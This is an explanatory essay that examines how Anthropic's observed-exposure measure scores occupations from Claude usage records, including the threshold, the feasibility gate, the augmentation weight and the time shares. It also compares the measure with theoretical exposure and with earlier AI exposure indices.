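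For the newer labels, including work use, Appel and colleagues set a lower standard of "directional accuracy", meaning that a label should point the right way even if individual answers are sometimes wrong. They compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. They say the final labels meet this standard but warn against treating any of them as exact.

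The choice of classifier also affects the results. When Anthropic classified the August Claude.ai conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, 49% counted as automation. With an older model, Sonnet 3.7, the share was 45%. For November, Anthropic used a third model, and the share was again 45%. The apparent drop since August is therefore no larger than the difference between two models labeling the same conversations, so it may not reflect any change in how people used Claude.

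### Changes since the measure's data

People also now use Claude in ways the original procedure didn't anticipate. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, largely through Claude Code, a tool that does programming work in many steps. Claude Code splits a job into smaller API requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. If the programmer gave Claude Code the postal code function, one instruction could produce several records. The automation share in the API data also fell sharply between November and February.

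The June 2026 release replaced the one-week samples with continuous daily sampling and reported Claude Code separately. In its data, when people produced a blog post or article in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session.

These changes will make future updates of observed exposure harder to interpret. An occupation's score could rise because more people use Claude for its tasks, or because the same people have switched to a product where they type fewer messages. Anthropic would need to run old and new samples through the same classifier and compare use within each product to tell these apart.

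## How the two are combined into a score

Massenkoff and McCrory score each task from its capability rating and its Claude usage records, then average the task scores to get an occupation's observed exposure. Their paper explains this briefly and leaves the mathematics to an appendix. Mouchel and colleagues write out the full formula, and Steele and Cruz give the same threshold and weights.

### The calculation in order

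For a single task:

1. Check its β. If β is 0, the task scores 0, however much people use Claude for it. This is the feasibility gate.
2. Count its work-related records in the August and November 2025 samples. If there are fewer than 100, the task scores 0. This is the usage threshold.
3. If the task passes both tests, find the automated share of its use, which runs from 0 (people always work on the task together with Claude) to 1 (people always hand it over).
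4. Calculate the task score as 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share.

For the occupation, multiply each task's score by its time share and add up the results.

Steele and Cruz equate 100 records with 0.0025% of traffic, as do Mouchel and colleagues. This implies a total of about four million records, which matches the combined size of the two samples. The percentage is therefore a share of everything Anthropic sampled, including personal use and coursework.

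A task scores either 0 or anything from 0.5 to 1. Mouchel and colleagues count 1,354 tasks with a positive score among the 17,992 in Anthropic's file, or 7.5%. About 56% of tasks pass the gate, so roughly 8,700 pass it but fail the threshold. Occupation scores are low as a result. Steele and Cruz report an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.12, so the programmers' score of 75% is very unusual.

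### How API use counts

The automated share combines two kinds of record that Massenkoff and McCrory treat differently. For Claude.ai, they keep only work conversations and use the collaboration labels to decide which ones were automated. For the API, according to Mouchel and colleagues, they count every record as automated:

automated share = (automated Claude.ai work conversations + all API records) ÷ (all Claude.ai work conversations + all API records)

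Suppose a task has 600 work conversations on Claude.ai, of which 30% are automated, and 400 API records. The automated share is (180 + 400) ÷ 1,000, or 0.58, so the task scores 0.79. A task that appears only in the API data scores 1.

The reasoning is that businesses using the API tend to build Claude more deeply into their workflows. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it overrides Anthropic's own labels, which classified 77% of API records in August as automation. If the formula used those labels, an API-only task with that average share would score about 0.89 instead of 1. The formula also doesn't filter out API records unrelated to work, although Anthropic's classifier labeled about a quarter of them that way in November. Both simplifications can only raise scores.

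API traffic matters most for occupations whose tasks businesses automate through software. Massenkoff and McCrory rank customer service representatives second in observed exposure, behind programmers, and explain that their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic. Data entry keyers rank third, with an observed exposure of 67%.

### A worked example

Imagine an occupation called museum assistant, with five tasks. All the figures are invented, and "records" means records that count toward the threshold.

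| Task | Time share | β | Records | Automated share | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer letters and emails from the public | 40% | 1 | 5,000 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B. Update the collection database | 25% | 0.5 | 400 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| C. Draft loan agreements | 15% | 1 | 60 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| D. Inspect arriving objects for damage | 10% | 0 | 300 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
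| E. Write exhibition labels | 10% | 1 | 2,000 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The museum assistant's observed exposure is 0.36 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.56.

Task C does not meet the threshold, even though a language model could do most of the drafting. Task D fails the gate because someone has to examine the object, although people do ask Claude about checking objects for damage, perhaps to find out what woodworm looks like. Task E passes both tests, but it gets the minimum positive score because people always write the labels together with Claude.

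The three tasks that count take up 75% of the assistant's time. The score is lower than that because of the discount for augmentation.

Now suppose task C has 40 more records in the sample of four million, for a total of 100, and half of the 100 are automated. Its score rises from 0 to 0.75, which adds 0.11 to the occupation's score and brings it to about 0.67.

### More use doesn't always mean a higher score

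Above the threshold, the amount of use doesn't affect the score. If task A had 100 or 50,000 records instead of 5,000, with the same automated share, the museum assistant would still score 0.56.

More use can even lower the score. Suppose task A gains another 5,000 records, doubling its total, and all of them come from people working collaboratively with Claude. The number of automated records stays at 4,000, so the automated share falls from 80% to 40%. The task score drops to 0.7 and the occupation's score to 0.48.

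The fixed sample size has a similar effect. Anthropic takes about a million records from each channel however much people use Claude, so a task's count depends on its share of Claude use. Suppose use of Claude for loan agreements grows by 50% while all Claude use doubles. If the loan agreement task had 100 records in the old sample, it would have about 75 in a new one of the same size, and its score would fall to 0. This could easily happen to a task outside software if coding grows faster than everything else. A lower score in a future update therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that people had stopped using AI for the task.

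The threshold also favors large occupations. If workers in two occupations use Claude equally often for tasks found only in their own job, an occupation with two million workers will produce a thousand times as many records as one with two thousand. The larger occupation's tasks could easily pass the threshold while every task in the smaller one scores 0.

The formula doesn't compare Claude use with how often people do the task in total, so a task score is better read as a yes-or-no indicator of noticeable use, adjusted for how people use Claude. Steele and Cruz go too far in suggesting that the score can be read as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling in late 2025. A task that workers perform millions of times a week would score at least 0.5 with 100 records, even if nearly all of them did it without AI.

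Splitting records evenly across similar tasks can also make the same use count twice or not at all. If two nearly identical tasks have 150 records between them, each gets 75 and neither meets the threshold. If they have 200, each gets 100 and both meet it.

There are good reasons to use a threshold instead of usage volume. Claude records are a poor measure of hours worked, and so many of them involve software work that a score proportional to volume would mostly measure coding. With a threshold, a task with modest but real use counts as much as a very popular one.

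The threshold of 100 also filters out classification errors, which is probably why it is well above the Economic Index's reporting minimum of 15. At the 14% error rate that Handa and colleagues found, the four million records would include about 560,000 wrong assignments, or roughly 31 per task if they were spread evenly. Many tasks would then pass a threshold of 15 by mistake, but most of those would fall short of 100. In practice, errors cluster around popular tasks and tasks similar to them, so some tasks probably still pass by mistake.

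### How much the capability rating adds

A β of 0.5 passes the gate just as a β of 1 does, so raising task B's rating to 1 would leave the museum assistant's score at 0.56, while lowering it to 0 would cut the score to 0.41. This simple gate seems better than multiplying each task's score by its β, which would halve B's contribution and give the occupation a score of about 0.49. Multiplying would treat a task that needs extra software as partly out of reach, but if people already use Claude for the task, the software either exists or wasn't needed.

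The need for a capability rating is less obvious in a measure built on real use, since only 3% of the Claude usage that Massenkoff and McCrory pooled was for tasks with a β of 0. Tasks with a β of 1 made up 68% of usage, and tasks with a β of 0.5 made up the other 29%.

The paper's text and chart describe this result slightly differently. In the text, 97% is the share of observed tasks rated feasible, while the chart's title and caption refer to shares of usage. A task with 100,000 records counts once in the first measure and 100,000 times in the second. The chart's description is probably correct, because the chart shows how usage divides among the three ratings, and the 97% is what remains after subtracting the chart's 3%.

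Claude use is concentrated in tasks with higher capability ratings. By Mouchel and colleagues' count, GPT-4 gave a β of 1 to 13.5% of tasks. Based on that count, those tasks get about five times their proportional share of Claude use. Tasks with a β of 0.5 get about 0.7 times their share, and tasks with a β of 0 get less than a tenth of theirs.

Among the tasks that pass the gate, however, β barely predicts which ones have a positive score. Mouchel and colleagues tested this on 1,863 such tasks. Given a random task with a positive score and a random task with a score of 0, β ranks the first one higher 54.3% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% for guessing. Both findings can be true if a few very popular tasks, many of them in software, account for most of the usage at a β of 1.

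Over all tasks, the same test gives 76.6%, but that figure is inflated because a task with a β of 0 can't have a positive score. Part of the agreement between the ratings and observed exposure therefore comes from the formula. Researchers who check a capability index against observed exposure need to allow for this, particularly if the index derives from the 2023 ratings.

The gate could affect many tasks even if only 3% of the four million records fall on tasks with a β of 0. That share is 120,000 records, and a task needs only 100 to count, so without the gate up to 1,200 more tasks could in principle have a positive score, compared with 1,354 now. The true number would be much lower, because usage is concentrated in a few tasks and some of those records aren't for work, but it could still be in the hundreds.

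Those extra tasks would also tend to take up much of a worker's day. Cooks currently score zero. Suppose that 100 work-related conversations about preparing food matched a cook's main task, and that this task took up half of a cook's time. Without the gate, cooks would score at least 0.25, even though Claude can't cook. Removing the gate would change programmers' scores less, because a language model can speed up most of their work. The gate therefore has little effect on scores for office work but probably lowers scores for manual work a lot, since people may ask Claude about tasks that they still have to do by hand.

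### The judgment calls

The judgment calls that Massenkoff and McCrory list include how β should enter the formula and how much use counts as significant. They also had to decide how much more weight to give automation than augmentation, and how to treat rare tasks that closely resemble common ones.

The half weight for augmentation is the least grounded of these. It is a compromise between 0, which would mean that only automated use matters to jobs, and 1, which would make the distinction between automation and augmentation irrelevant. Massenkoff and McCrory did not estimate it from data on what happens to workers, and it is unrelated to the 0.5 in β, which stands for a need for extra software.

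Some economists doubt that the distinction between automation and augmentation is reliable enough to depend on heavily. Ajay Agrawal and colleagues, whom Steele and Cruz cite, argue that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation". If Claude writes a report that used to require an analyst, the analyst has lost a task, but a less specialized colleague may now be able to produce the report. The conversation gets the same label whichever worker is considered. One could reply that the weight needs to be right only on average across hundreds of occupations, but this can be tested only against employment data.

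Massenkoff and McCrory also decided not to consider how well Claude performs. Two months earlier, they, Appel and other colleagues had published a different measure of job coverage, which weighted each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance within the job. They reported that job exposure looks different when success rates are included. If Claude succeeded in only 60% of the records for task A, weighting by success rate would reduce that task's contribution to observed exposure from 0.36 to about 0.22. One argument for leaving out success rates is that they are Claude's own judgments. Another is that people wouldn't keep giving Claude work it usually gets wrong, although 100 records could come largely from people trying Claude on the task once.

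### Stable rankings, unstable levels

Massenkoff and McCrory recalculated the scores under many alternative choices and compared the resulting rankings of occupations using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. They describe the correlations as "exceedingly high".

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting, but it doesn't show that an occupation's score would stay close to its published value. The table below shows the museum assistant's score under three different weights for augmentation. It also includes two more invented occupations: a box office clerk with 30% of working time in covered tasks, half of it automated, and a ticket reseller with 60%, all of it automated.

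| Weight on augmentation | Museum assistant | Box office clerk | Ticket reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The museum assistant always ranks above the box office clerk, but both scores double between the first row and the last. The order can change for other pairs, since the museum assistant moves ahead of the ticket reseller when the weight is 1. Massenkoff and McCrory's result suggests that such reversals are uncommon in the real data, or small when they happen.

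A high rank correlation can also hide large changes for individual occupations. Mouchel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.91 across 923 occupations between the 2023 ratings and their own index fitted to Claude use. But the average score fell from 0.345 to 0.245, and the scores of some occupations, such as court reporters, changed much more. The correlation is high largely because both indexes rank desk jobs above manual ones, as almost any reasonable method would. Massenkoff and McCrory's alternatives are variations on a single method, so they probably differ less than these two indexes do, but a high correlation between them could still hide large changes for some occupations.

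Rankings are enough for some purposes. Massenkoff and McCrory's main employment comparison uses the quarter of workers with the highest scores, and that group would change little if every score rose by half. The comparison group is more sensitive to the threshold for counting a task, because it consists of the 30% of workers whose occupations score exactly zero, usually because none of their tasks reached 100 records. With a threshold of 50, some of those occupations would score above zero and leave the group, even if they stayed near the bottom of the ranking.

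Other uses depend on the level of the scores, such as stating that programmers are 75% covered or estimating how much employment changes for every ten points of exposure. If a different weight doubled all the scores, the estimated change in employment would halve even though nothing in the labor market had changed.

Outside researchers can test only some of these choices. Yu points out that the threshold, the gate and the extra weight for automation are already built into the task scores that Anthropic released, so the scores don't simply measure adoption. A task with a score of 0 might have had 99 work-related records or none. But researchers can change how they average the tasks. Yu gave every task in an occupation equal weight instead of weighting tasks by time share, and kept only occupations with scores for at least 60% of their tasks.

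### Where the time shares come from

According to Mouchel and colleagues, Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the time shares, because O\*NET's surveys cover how often workers perform each task and how important it is, but not how long it takes. They probably used the estimates that McCrory and Alex Tamkin had produced in 2025 by giving a model a short description of each task and asking how much of their time workers in the occupation spend on it. Tamkin and McCrory checked that different versions of the prompt gave consistent answers, but did not compare the answers with records of how people spend their time.

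Claude sorts the records into tasks and also estimates how much each task matters to the job. If Claude tends to overestimate how long people spend on writing and analysis compared with meetings and errands, the scores of most office jobs will be too high.

Time shares can greatly affect an individual occupation's score. Suppose museum assistants really spend 25% of their time answering the public and 30% drafting loan agreements, instead of 40% and 15%. Their score would fall from 0.56 to about 0.43, even if Claude usage stayed the same.

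In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) tried to better estimate how much time workers spend on nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. They split this time into how often a worker does a task and how long it takes each time. They took the frequencies from O\*NET's surveys. For the durations, they first asked a language model, but combining its answers with the frequencies implied that people work more hours than they do.

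They then gave GPT-5.2 an easier question. For each pair of tasks in an occupation, it judged which one takes longer to do once, and the researchers turned these judgments into a ranking. Next, they solved for task durations that matched the ranking and added up to a seven-hour working day. In 64% of occupations, no set of durations met every constraint, so they dropped parts of the ranking, starting with the shortest tasks.

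As a check on the rankings, 52 workers in five occupations compared tasks from their own jobs. The model-based rankings agreed with the workers' combined ranking about as well as individual workers' rankings did. This supports the order of the durations but not the final time shares, which no one checked against diaries or timesheets.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their time shares to capability ratings made with an updated version of the 2023 rubric. Eloundou and colleagues had used a cruder weighting, in which a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one. Replacing it with time shares lowered exposure for most occupations and raised it for the most exposed. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations dropped out of the top 25, and nine of those were clerical or customer service jobs. The table shows the share of each occupation that counts as exposed under the two weightings:

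| Occupation | Core and supplemental weights | Time shares |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% |
| Computer programmers | 70% | 91% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

A language model can help massage therapists keep records and write treatment plans, but they spend most of their day giving massages. Many of an actuary's tasks involve explaining or negotiating, but actuaries spend nearly all of their time on a few analytical ones.

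Observed exposure already uses time shares, so these results show what it would lose by going back to simpler weights, not that it is wrong. The more relevant comparison is between the new time shares and Tamkin and McCrory's, which agree only moderately. Across 16,510 tasks, the rank correlation is 0.55, and one set of estimates explains about 24% of the variation in the other. These figures may overstate the agreement, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose one of their settings partly to maximize the correlation with the earlier estimates.

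Massenkoff and McCrory report that their results are insensitive to time weighting, according to Steele and Cruz. This is compatible with the moderate agreement because weights matter only where some of an occupation's tasks count and others don't. Occupations with no covered tasks, which hold 30% of workers, score zero whatever the time shares are. Even where weights matter, errors for individual tasks can partly cancel out. The time shares are therefore unlikely to change the broad ranking, but they could easily move a single office job's score by ten points or more.

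A researcher could identify those jobs fairly easily by recalculating observed exposure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have released their time shares and Anthropic has released its task scores, and combining the two would cover most occupations.

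## What the gap between possible and observed use means

In computer and mathematical occupations, a language model could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but observed exposure is only 33%. In office and administrative work, the theoretical figure is 90%. Massenkoff and McCrory plot both measures on one chart, where observed exposure covers a far smaller area than theoretical exposure.

Yanatma (2026), in *How AI will reshape work*, gives theoretical figures for all 22 occupational groups on the chart and observed figures for the leading ones:

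| Occupational group | Theoretical exposure | Observed exposure | Observed as a share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94.3% | 35.8% | 38% |
| Office and administrative | 90.0% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Business and finance | 94.3% | 28.4% | 30% |
| Sales | 62.0% | 26.9% | 43% |
| Legal | 89.0% | 20.4% | 23% |
| Arts and media | 83.7% | 19.2% | 23% |
| Education and library | 61.7% | 18.2% | 30% |
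| Architecture and engineering | 84.8% | about 4% | 5% |

Yanatma's observed figure for computer and mathematical work is higher than the 33% in the paper's text. The reason is unclear, but the difference is small compared with the gap between possible and observed use. Theoretical exposure is also high for management (91.3%), moderate for healthcare practitioners (59.9%), and low for transportation (12.1%) and grounds maintenance (3.9%).

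To calculate each group's figure, Massenkoff and McCrory average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by time share, then average the occupations in the group, weighted by the number of people they employ. A group's figure therefore mostly reflects its largest occupations, which is how programmers can score 75% in a group that averages about a third. For example, a group with 100,000 workers in an occupation scoring 75% and 900,000 in one scoring 30% would average 34.5%.

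Programmers come first, at 74.5%. Customer service representatives follow at 70.1%, then data entry keyers at 67.1%, with medical record specialists just behind them at 66.7%. Scores this high are rare, and most occupations are close to zero. Steele and Cruz found a mean of 8% across 872 occupations, counting each occupation equally regardless of how many people work in it. Programmers are more than five standard deviations above that mean. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score exactly zero.

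### What a score of 75% means

The formula doesn't include how often programmers do a task without AI. Their score therefore can't show what share of their work has moved to Claude, though it is easy to misread that way.

Programmers have an observed exposure of 75%. Each task that counts toward this figure scores between 0.5 and 1, so these tasks take up at least 75% of a programmer's time and could take up all of it. If they take up exactly 75%, all of their recorded use counts as automated, compared with about half if they take up all of the time.

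The 75% figure is also not the share of programmers who use AI. If every programmer used Claude daily, but only to write documentation, which took up 10% of their time, the occupation would score at most 10%. If instead one programmer in fifty used Claude for everything, the occupation could score 75% or more, as long as those few people produced enough records.

The score isn't the chance of losing the job either, since the calculation doesn't even include a time period.

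Anthropic later described observed exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks "we already see being done with Claude". This is roughly right but omits the discount for tasks that people do together with Claude. If people used Claude for every task in an occupation, but only as an assistant, the occupation would score 50%.

### What a score of zero means

Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers and dressing room attendants all score zero. Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, describes such jobs as "requiring physical presence that no LLM can replicate". This is true of most of a dishwasher's day, but Massenkoff and McCrory say the jobs score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's data to meet the threshold.

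The difference matters because few jobs are entirely physical. Theoretical exposure is 16.9% in food preparation and serving and 18.4% in installation and repair, so both groups include some work that a language model could speed up. A mechanic might write estimates, for example, and a cook might plan menus. If such a task scores zero, people may rarely use AI for it, or they may use another company's product. If a restaurant took bookings through a chatbot built on a different model, that use would not appear in Anthropic's records.

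When an occupation scores zero, the ratings of its tasks can help show which of these explanations applies. A β of 0 suggests the work was beyond a language model, at least in 2023. If β is above 0, the task scores zero because it had too few records, and data from other AI companies could show whether people use AI for it elsewhere.

Robots may be able to do work that language models cannot. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots, although transportation has one of the lowest theoretical exposures to language models. For now, cost protects most of these workers, because robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic estimates that this share will reach 10% in 40 years if robot prices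 fall as they have in the past.

### What the theoretical figure counts

The 94% for computer and mathematical work could be the average β, in which a task that needs added software counts as half, or the share of work with a β above 0, in which it counts in full. The paper's wording allows either reading, because the text describes the blue area as β, while the caption calls it the share of tasks that language models "could theoretically perform".

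The figures are very likely shares rather than average β values. For β to average 0.94, tasks with a β of 1 would need to fill at least 88% of working time, even if every other task had a β of 0.5. For managers, the minimum would be about 83%. Yet GPT-4 gave a β of 1 to only 13.5% of all tasks.

The simple average of the 22 theoretical figures is 51%, which is also much closer to the share of tasks with a β above 0 than to the average β. In GPT-4's ratings, about 55% of tasks have a β above 0, while the average β across all tasks is about 0.35. Eloundou and colleagues likewise estimated that 47% to 56% of tasks could be done much faster once software built on language models was included. This check is rough because the groups differ in size.

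The chart therefore compares observed exposure with γ, the upper bound of the 2023 ratings. Plotting the average β instead would shrink the blue area considerably and remove part of the apparent gap without any change in how people use Claude.

An advantage of using the share for the comparison is that observed exposure can never exceed it. Observed exposure could exceed an average β if, for example, an occupation's tasks all had a β of 0.5 and were all fully automated. The average β would then be 50% and observed exposure would be 100%.

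Under either version, the theoretical figure is about whether models can speed up tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption* accurately says that models could "speed up" 94% of computer and mathematical tasks. It also notes that the usage data cover only Claude and warns that the theoretical estimate may be wrong. Angelo instead writes that models are theoretically capable of "handling" 94% of these workers' tasks, which suggests that the workers are no longer needed. But a programmer who finishes a task in half the time with a model's help is still needed for that half. The paper's caption could lead readers to the same mistake because it uses the word "perform".

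The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge considers "twice as fast" a narrow definition of theoretical capability. A task would get a β of 0 even if a model cut the time it takes by 40%, or improved the result without saving any time. But the standard is also looser than many readers would expect, since a model can meet it without being able to finish the task alone.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap comes from the formula, because the theoretical figure counts every feasible task in full, while observed exposure discounts tasks by up to half for collaborative use. In computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, so the tasks with enough usage records to count take up between 33% and 66% of working time. If half of the use for those tasks is automated, they take up 44%. The discount would then explain 11 points of the 61-point gap, and tasks with too few records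 would explain the other 50.

The threshold may explain some of those 50 points, and it probably matters more in engineering. O\*NET divides engineers into many specialties, such as civil, nuclear and mining, so each specialty's tasks may appear in few records even if engineers as a whole use Claude fairly often. There are more sales workers, and many of their tasks are common forms of writing. These differences could help explain why observed exposure reaches 43% of the theoretical figure in sales but only 5% in architecture and engineering. Engineers may also do more of their work in specialized design software or need a licensed colleague to approve it, and the scores can't separate these causes.

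Massenkoff and McCrory attribute the gap to limits of the models, as well as to the legal obstacles, software obstacles and need for checking that could explain why drug refills are missing from the Claude usage data. They don't estimate how much each contributes.

Some of the gap may reflect the models' limits rather than unused potential. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. O\*NET describes a task in one sentence, which can cover anything from a ten-minute job to a week of work. Claude might be able to help with the short version but not the long one, yet the task has a single β.

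Human checking can use up much of the time a model saves on drafting. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, and a model cuts that to 20 minutes. If the employer then requires someone to check every figure, and this takes 25 minutes in total, the whole job takes 45 minutes, which is still more than half the original time. Better models might make such checks shorter, but an employer or regulator may still require them where mistakes would be serious.

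Software takes longer to spread than a chatbot because a company has to build or buy it and then reorganize work around it. Eloundou and colleagues compare language models to earlier general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, which reached their full potential only after businesses worked out new procedures, at considerable cost. They did not predict how quickly people would adopt language models. A β of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the software should exist by a particular date, and low observed exposure less than three years after the ratings is not surprising.

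Some of the missing use happens outside the data. Eloundou and colleagues mention legal research tools and coding assistants built on language models, and such tools can appear in the data only if they send their requests directly to Anthropic. Claude's users also differ from the workforce as a whole, so the share of use that the data misses probably varies a lot between fields.

In a survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than the observed exposure for their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure.

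This supports the view that AI could do more than the observed scores show, at least for people who already use Claude. Anthropic suggests that the survey answers are higher than those scores partly because not everyone does every task in an occupation, and because the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. The answers also fall below theoretical exposure, but that is less informative. AI doing a task alone is a stricter standard than AI halving the time it takes, so a worker could agree with every 2023 rating and still report a much lower share.

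### Whether observed use will catch up

Massenkoff and McCrory predict that "the red area will grow to cover the blue" as capabilities advance, adoption spreads and deployment deepens. They also note that many tasks, such as pruning trees and representing clients in court, lie outside the blue area.

If all three conditions held completely, the prediction would be close to true by definition, so the claim to assess is that they will hold, including for tasks that people now choose or are required to do themselves. This seems plausible for drafting and data entry, where the main obstacles are habit and missing software. It is less certain where a law or professional rule requires a person's judgment, because improving the model doesn't remove that requirement.

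Massenkoff and McCrory don't mention that, under the formula, observed exposure can equal theoretical exposure only if all recorded use of every feasible task is automated. If people used Claude for every feasible task in computer and mathematical occupations, but always collaboratively, observed exposure would reach only 47%. Collaborative use rose slightly from 52% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. However, a move from chat to the API would raise the scores, because the formula treats all API records as automated.

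Full coverage would also require Claude use to become much less concentrated. About 10,000 tasks have a β above 0, and each would need 100 records, so a million of the sample's four million records would have to be spread almost perfectly evenly across them. These tasks range from debugging software to the paperwork of small specialist trades. Only 1,354 tasks have a positive score now. Full coverage is arithmetically possible, but rare tasks could miss the threshold indefinitely even if everyone who does them uses Claude. A larger sample would make the threshold easier to reach if it stayed at 100 records.

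The blue area is also fixed at what GPT-4 rated as feasible in 2023. Close to six in ten respondents to Anthropic's survey expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and the expected increase was about the same in occupations with low and high exposure. If they are right, the true theoretical area is growing, including in fields where it is now small. Observed exposure can't reflect that growth until someone updates the ratings.

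Massenkoff and McCrory give no date for their prediction, so slow growth can't refute it. The evidence against it would be stronger if AI tools became common in a field and observed exposure still leveled off far below the theoretical figure. Engineering would be a good test because its gap is large. If most engineering firms used language models and the score stayed near 4%, either the 2023 ratings were too high or the measure was missing the use. Records from other AI companies would help show which. The prediction would also be weakened if people tried Claude on many tasks and then gave up. Those tasks would pass the threshold in one sample and fall below it in later ones, even after allowing for changes in the overall mix of Claude use.

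## How the measure differs from earlier exposure indices

Researchers began scoring occupations for exposure to AI years before ChatGPT. Because there was little use of AI at work to observe, they relied on expert judgment, crowd ratings and patents. Steele and Cruz compared seven measures: four of these early indices, a score from *GPTs are GPTs*, Anthropic's observed exposure and a usage measure of their own. The measures often ranked quite different jobs as the most exposed.

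### Four indices from before ChatGPT

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne treated each job as a single unit in *The future of employment* (2017). They labeled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, based on O\*NET's task descriptions. They fitted a statistical model to those labels, using nine O\*NET ratings of things they considered hard to automate. Four ratings covered social skills (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others), two covered creativity (originality and artistic skill), and three covered physical demands (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in awkward positions). The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being fully automatable. The probabilities average 0.5, and about 90% are for occupations they had not labeled.

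Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) scored work activities instead of whole jobs. They had crowd workers rate how well 2,069 O\*NET activities suited machine learning, using 23 criteria such as how routine the work is, whether data exist to learn from, and how much is at stake, with higher stakes lowering the score. Every occupation scored between 2.83 and 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, so small differences in the ratings could move an occupation a long way in the ranking.

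Michael Webb (2020) measured exposure without raters. He extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. For instance, a patent on classifying images would raise the score of an occupation whose tasks include sorting photographs. The method favors hardware and scientific tools because it tracks what inventors patent, and much of what people do with a chatbot is hard to patent.

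Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) started from ten AI applications that were improving quickly, including translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games. They asked 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, whether each application could be used for each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score depends on how important and common those abilities are in the job.

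The table shows the two highest-ranked occupations in each index and how its scores relate to pay. For the index by Eloundou and colleagues, Steele and Cruz used a separate "automation" score, in which GPT-4 rated how much of each task a model could do completely.

| Index | Evidence | Highest-ranked occupations | Relationship with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels on 70 jobs | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Strongly negative |
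| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Crowd ratings of activities | Mechanical drafters, morticians | None |
| Webb | Patent titles | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Positive |
| Felten and colleagues | Crowd ratings of abilities | Genetic counselors, financial examiners | Positive (strongest) |
| Eloundou and colleagues | GPT-4 ratings of tasks | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Positive |
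| Steele and Cruz | Claude and ChatGPT use | Database warehouse specialists, business intelligence analysts | Positive |
| Observed exposure | Claude use and β | Computer programmers, customer service representatives | Positive |

Frey and Osborne's scores resemble the pattern of earlier automation, which mostly replaced routine manual and office work, so low-paid jobs look the most exposed. In the newer indices, better-paid jobs look the most exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, just before ChatGPT came out, workers in the top quarter of observed exposure earned 47% more on average than workers with none.

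Mechanical drafters and civil engineering technicians rank near the top of two early indices, but observed exposure for their occupational group, architecture and engineering, is only about 4%. An economist studying "AI-exposed workers" would therefore study rather different people depending on the index.

### Measures that start from use

Like observed exposure, an earlier measure drew on records of AI use. As Steele and Cruz note, Handa and colleagues found in early 2025 that 36% of US occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. That figure includes tasks with fairly little use, and it doesn't require a β above 0 or separate work from personal use. Massenkoff and McCrory counted only work-related use on tasks with a β above 0, set a higher usage threshold and gave augmentation less weight. Each change can only lower a score, which helps explain why average observed exposure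 is just 8%.

Replacing judgments with usage data doesn't necessarily change which occupations look exposed. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, used Anthropic's early usage data to update a 2023 study in which the Pew Research Center judged how exposed different work activities were. The activities people used Claude for differed from what Pew had expected, but most of Pew's findings about occupations and demographic groups held up, including that women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men. Averaging over a whole job probably hides many errors about single activities.

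Evidence from another company's product supports the same conclusion. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft used Bing Copilot conversations to measure how applicable generative AI is to each occupation. Schaal's *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.7 between these data and the 2023 ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*.

This can be true even though Mouchel and colleagues found that, among tasks that pass the gate, β barely predicts which ones have a positive score. A rating can separate accountants from roofers without showing which of an accountant's tasks people do with AI. If β works this way, usage data add less to the broad ranking of occupations than to the ordering of desk jobs, where nearly everything is feasible.

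Steele and Cruz built their own measure without β. They sorted tasks by how many requests Claude received for them in August 2025 and assumed a level of exposure for each band:

| Tasks, by Claude use | Average requests per task | Assumed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Most used | 1,829 | 80% |
| Second band | 103 | 70% |
| Third band | 29 | 60% |
| Fourth band | 16 | 50% |
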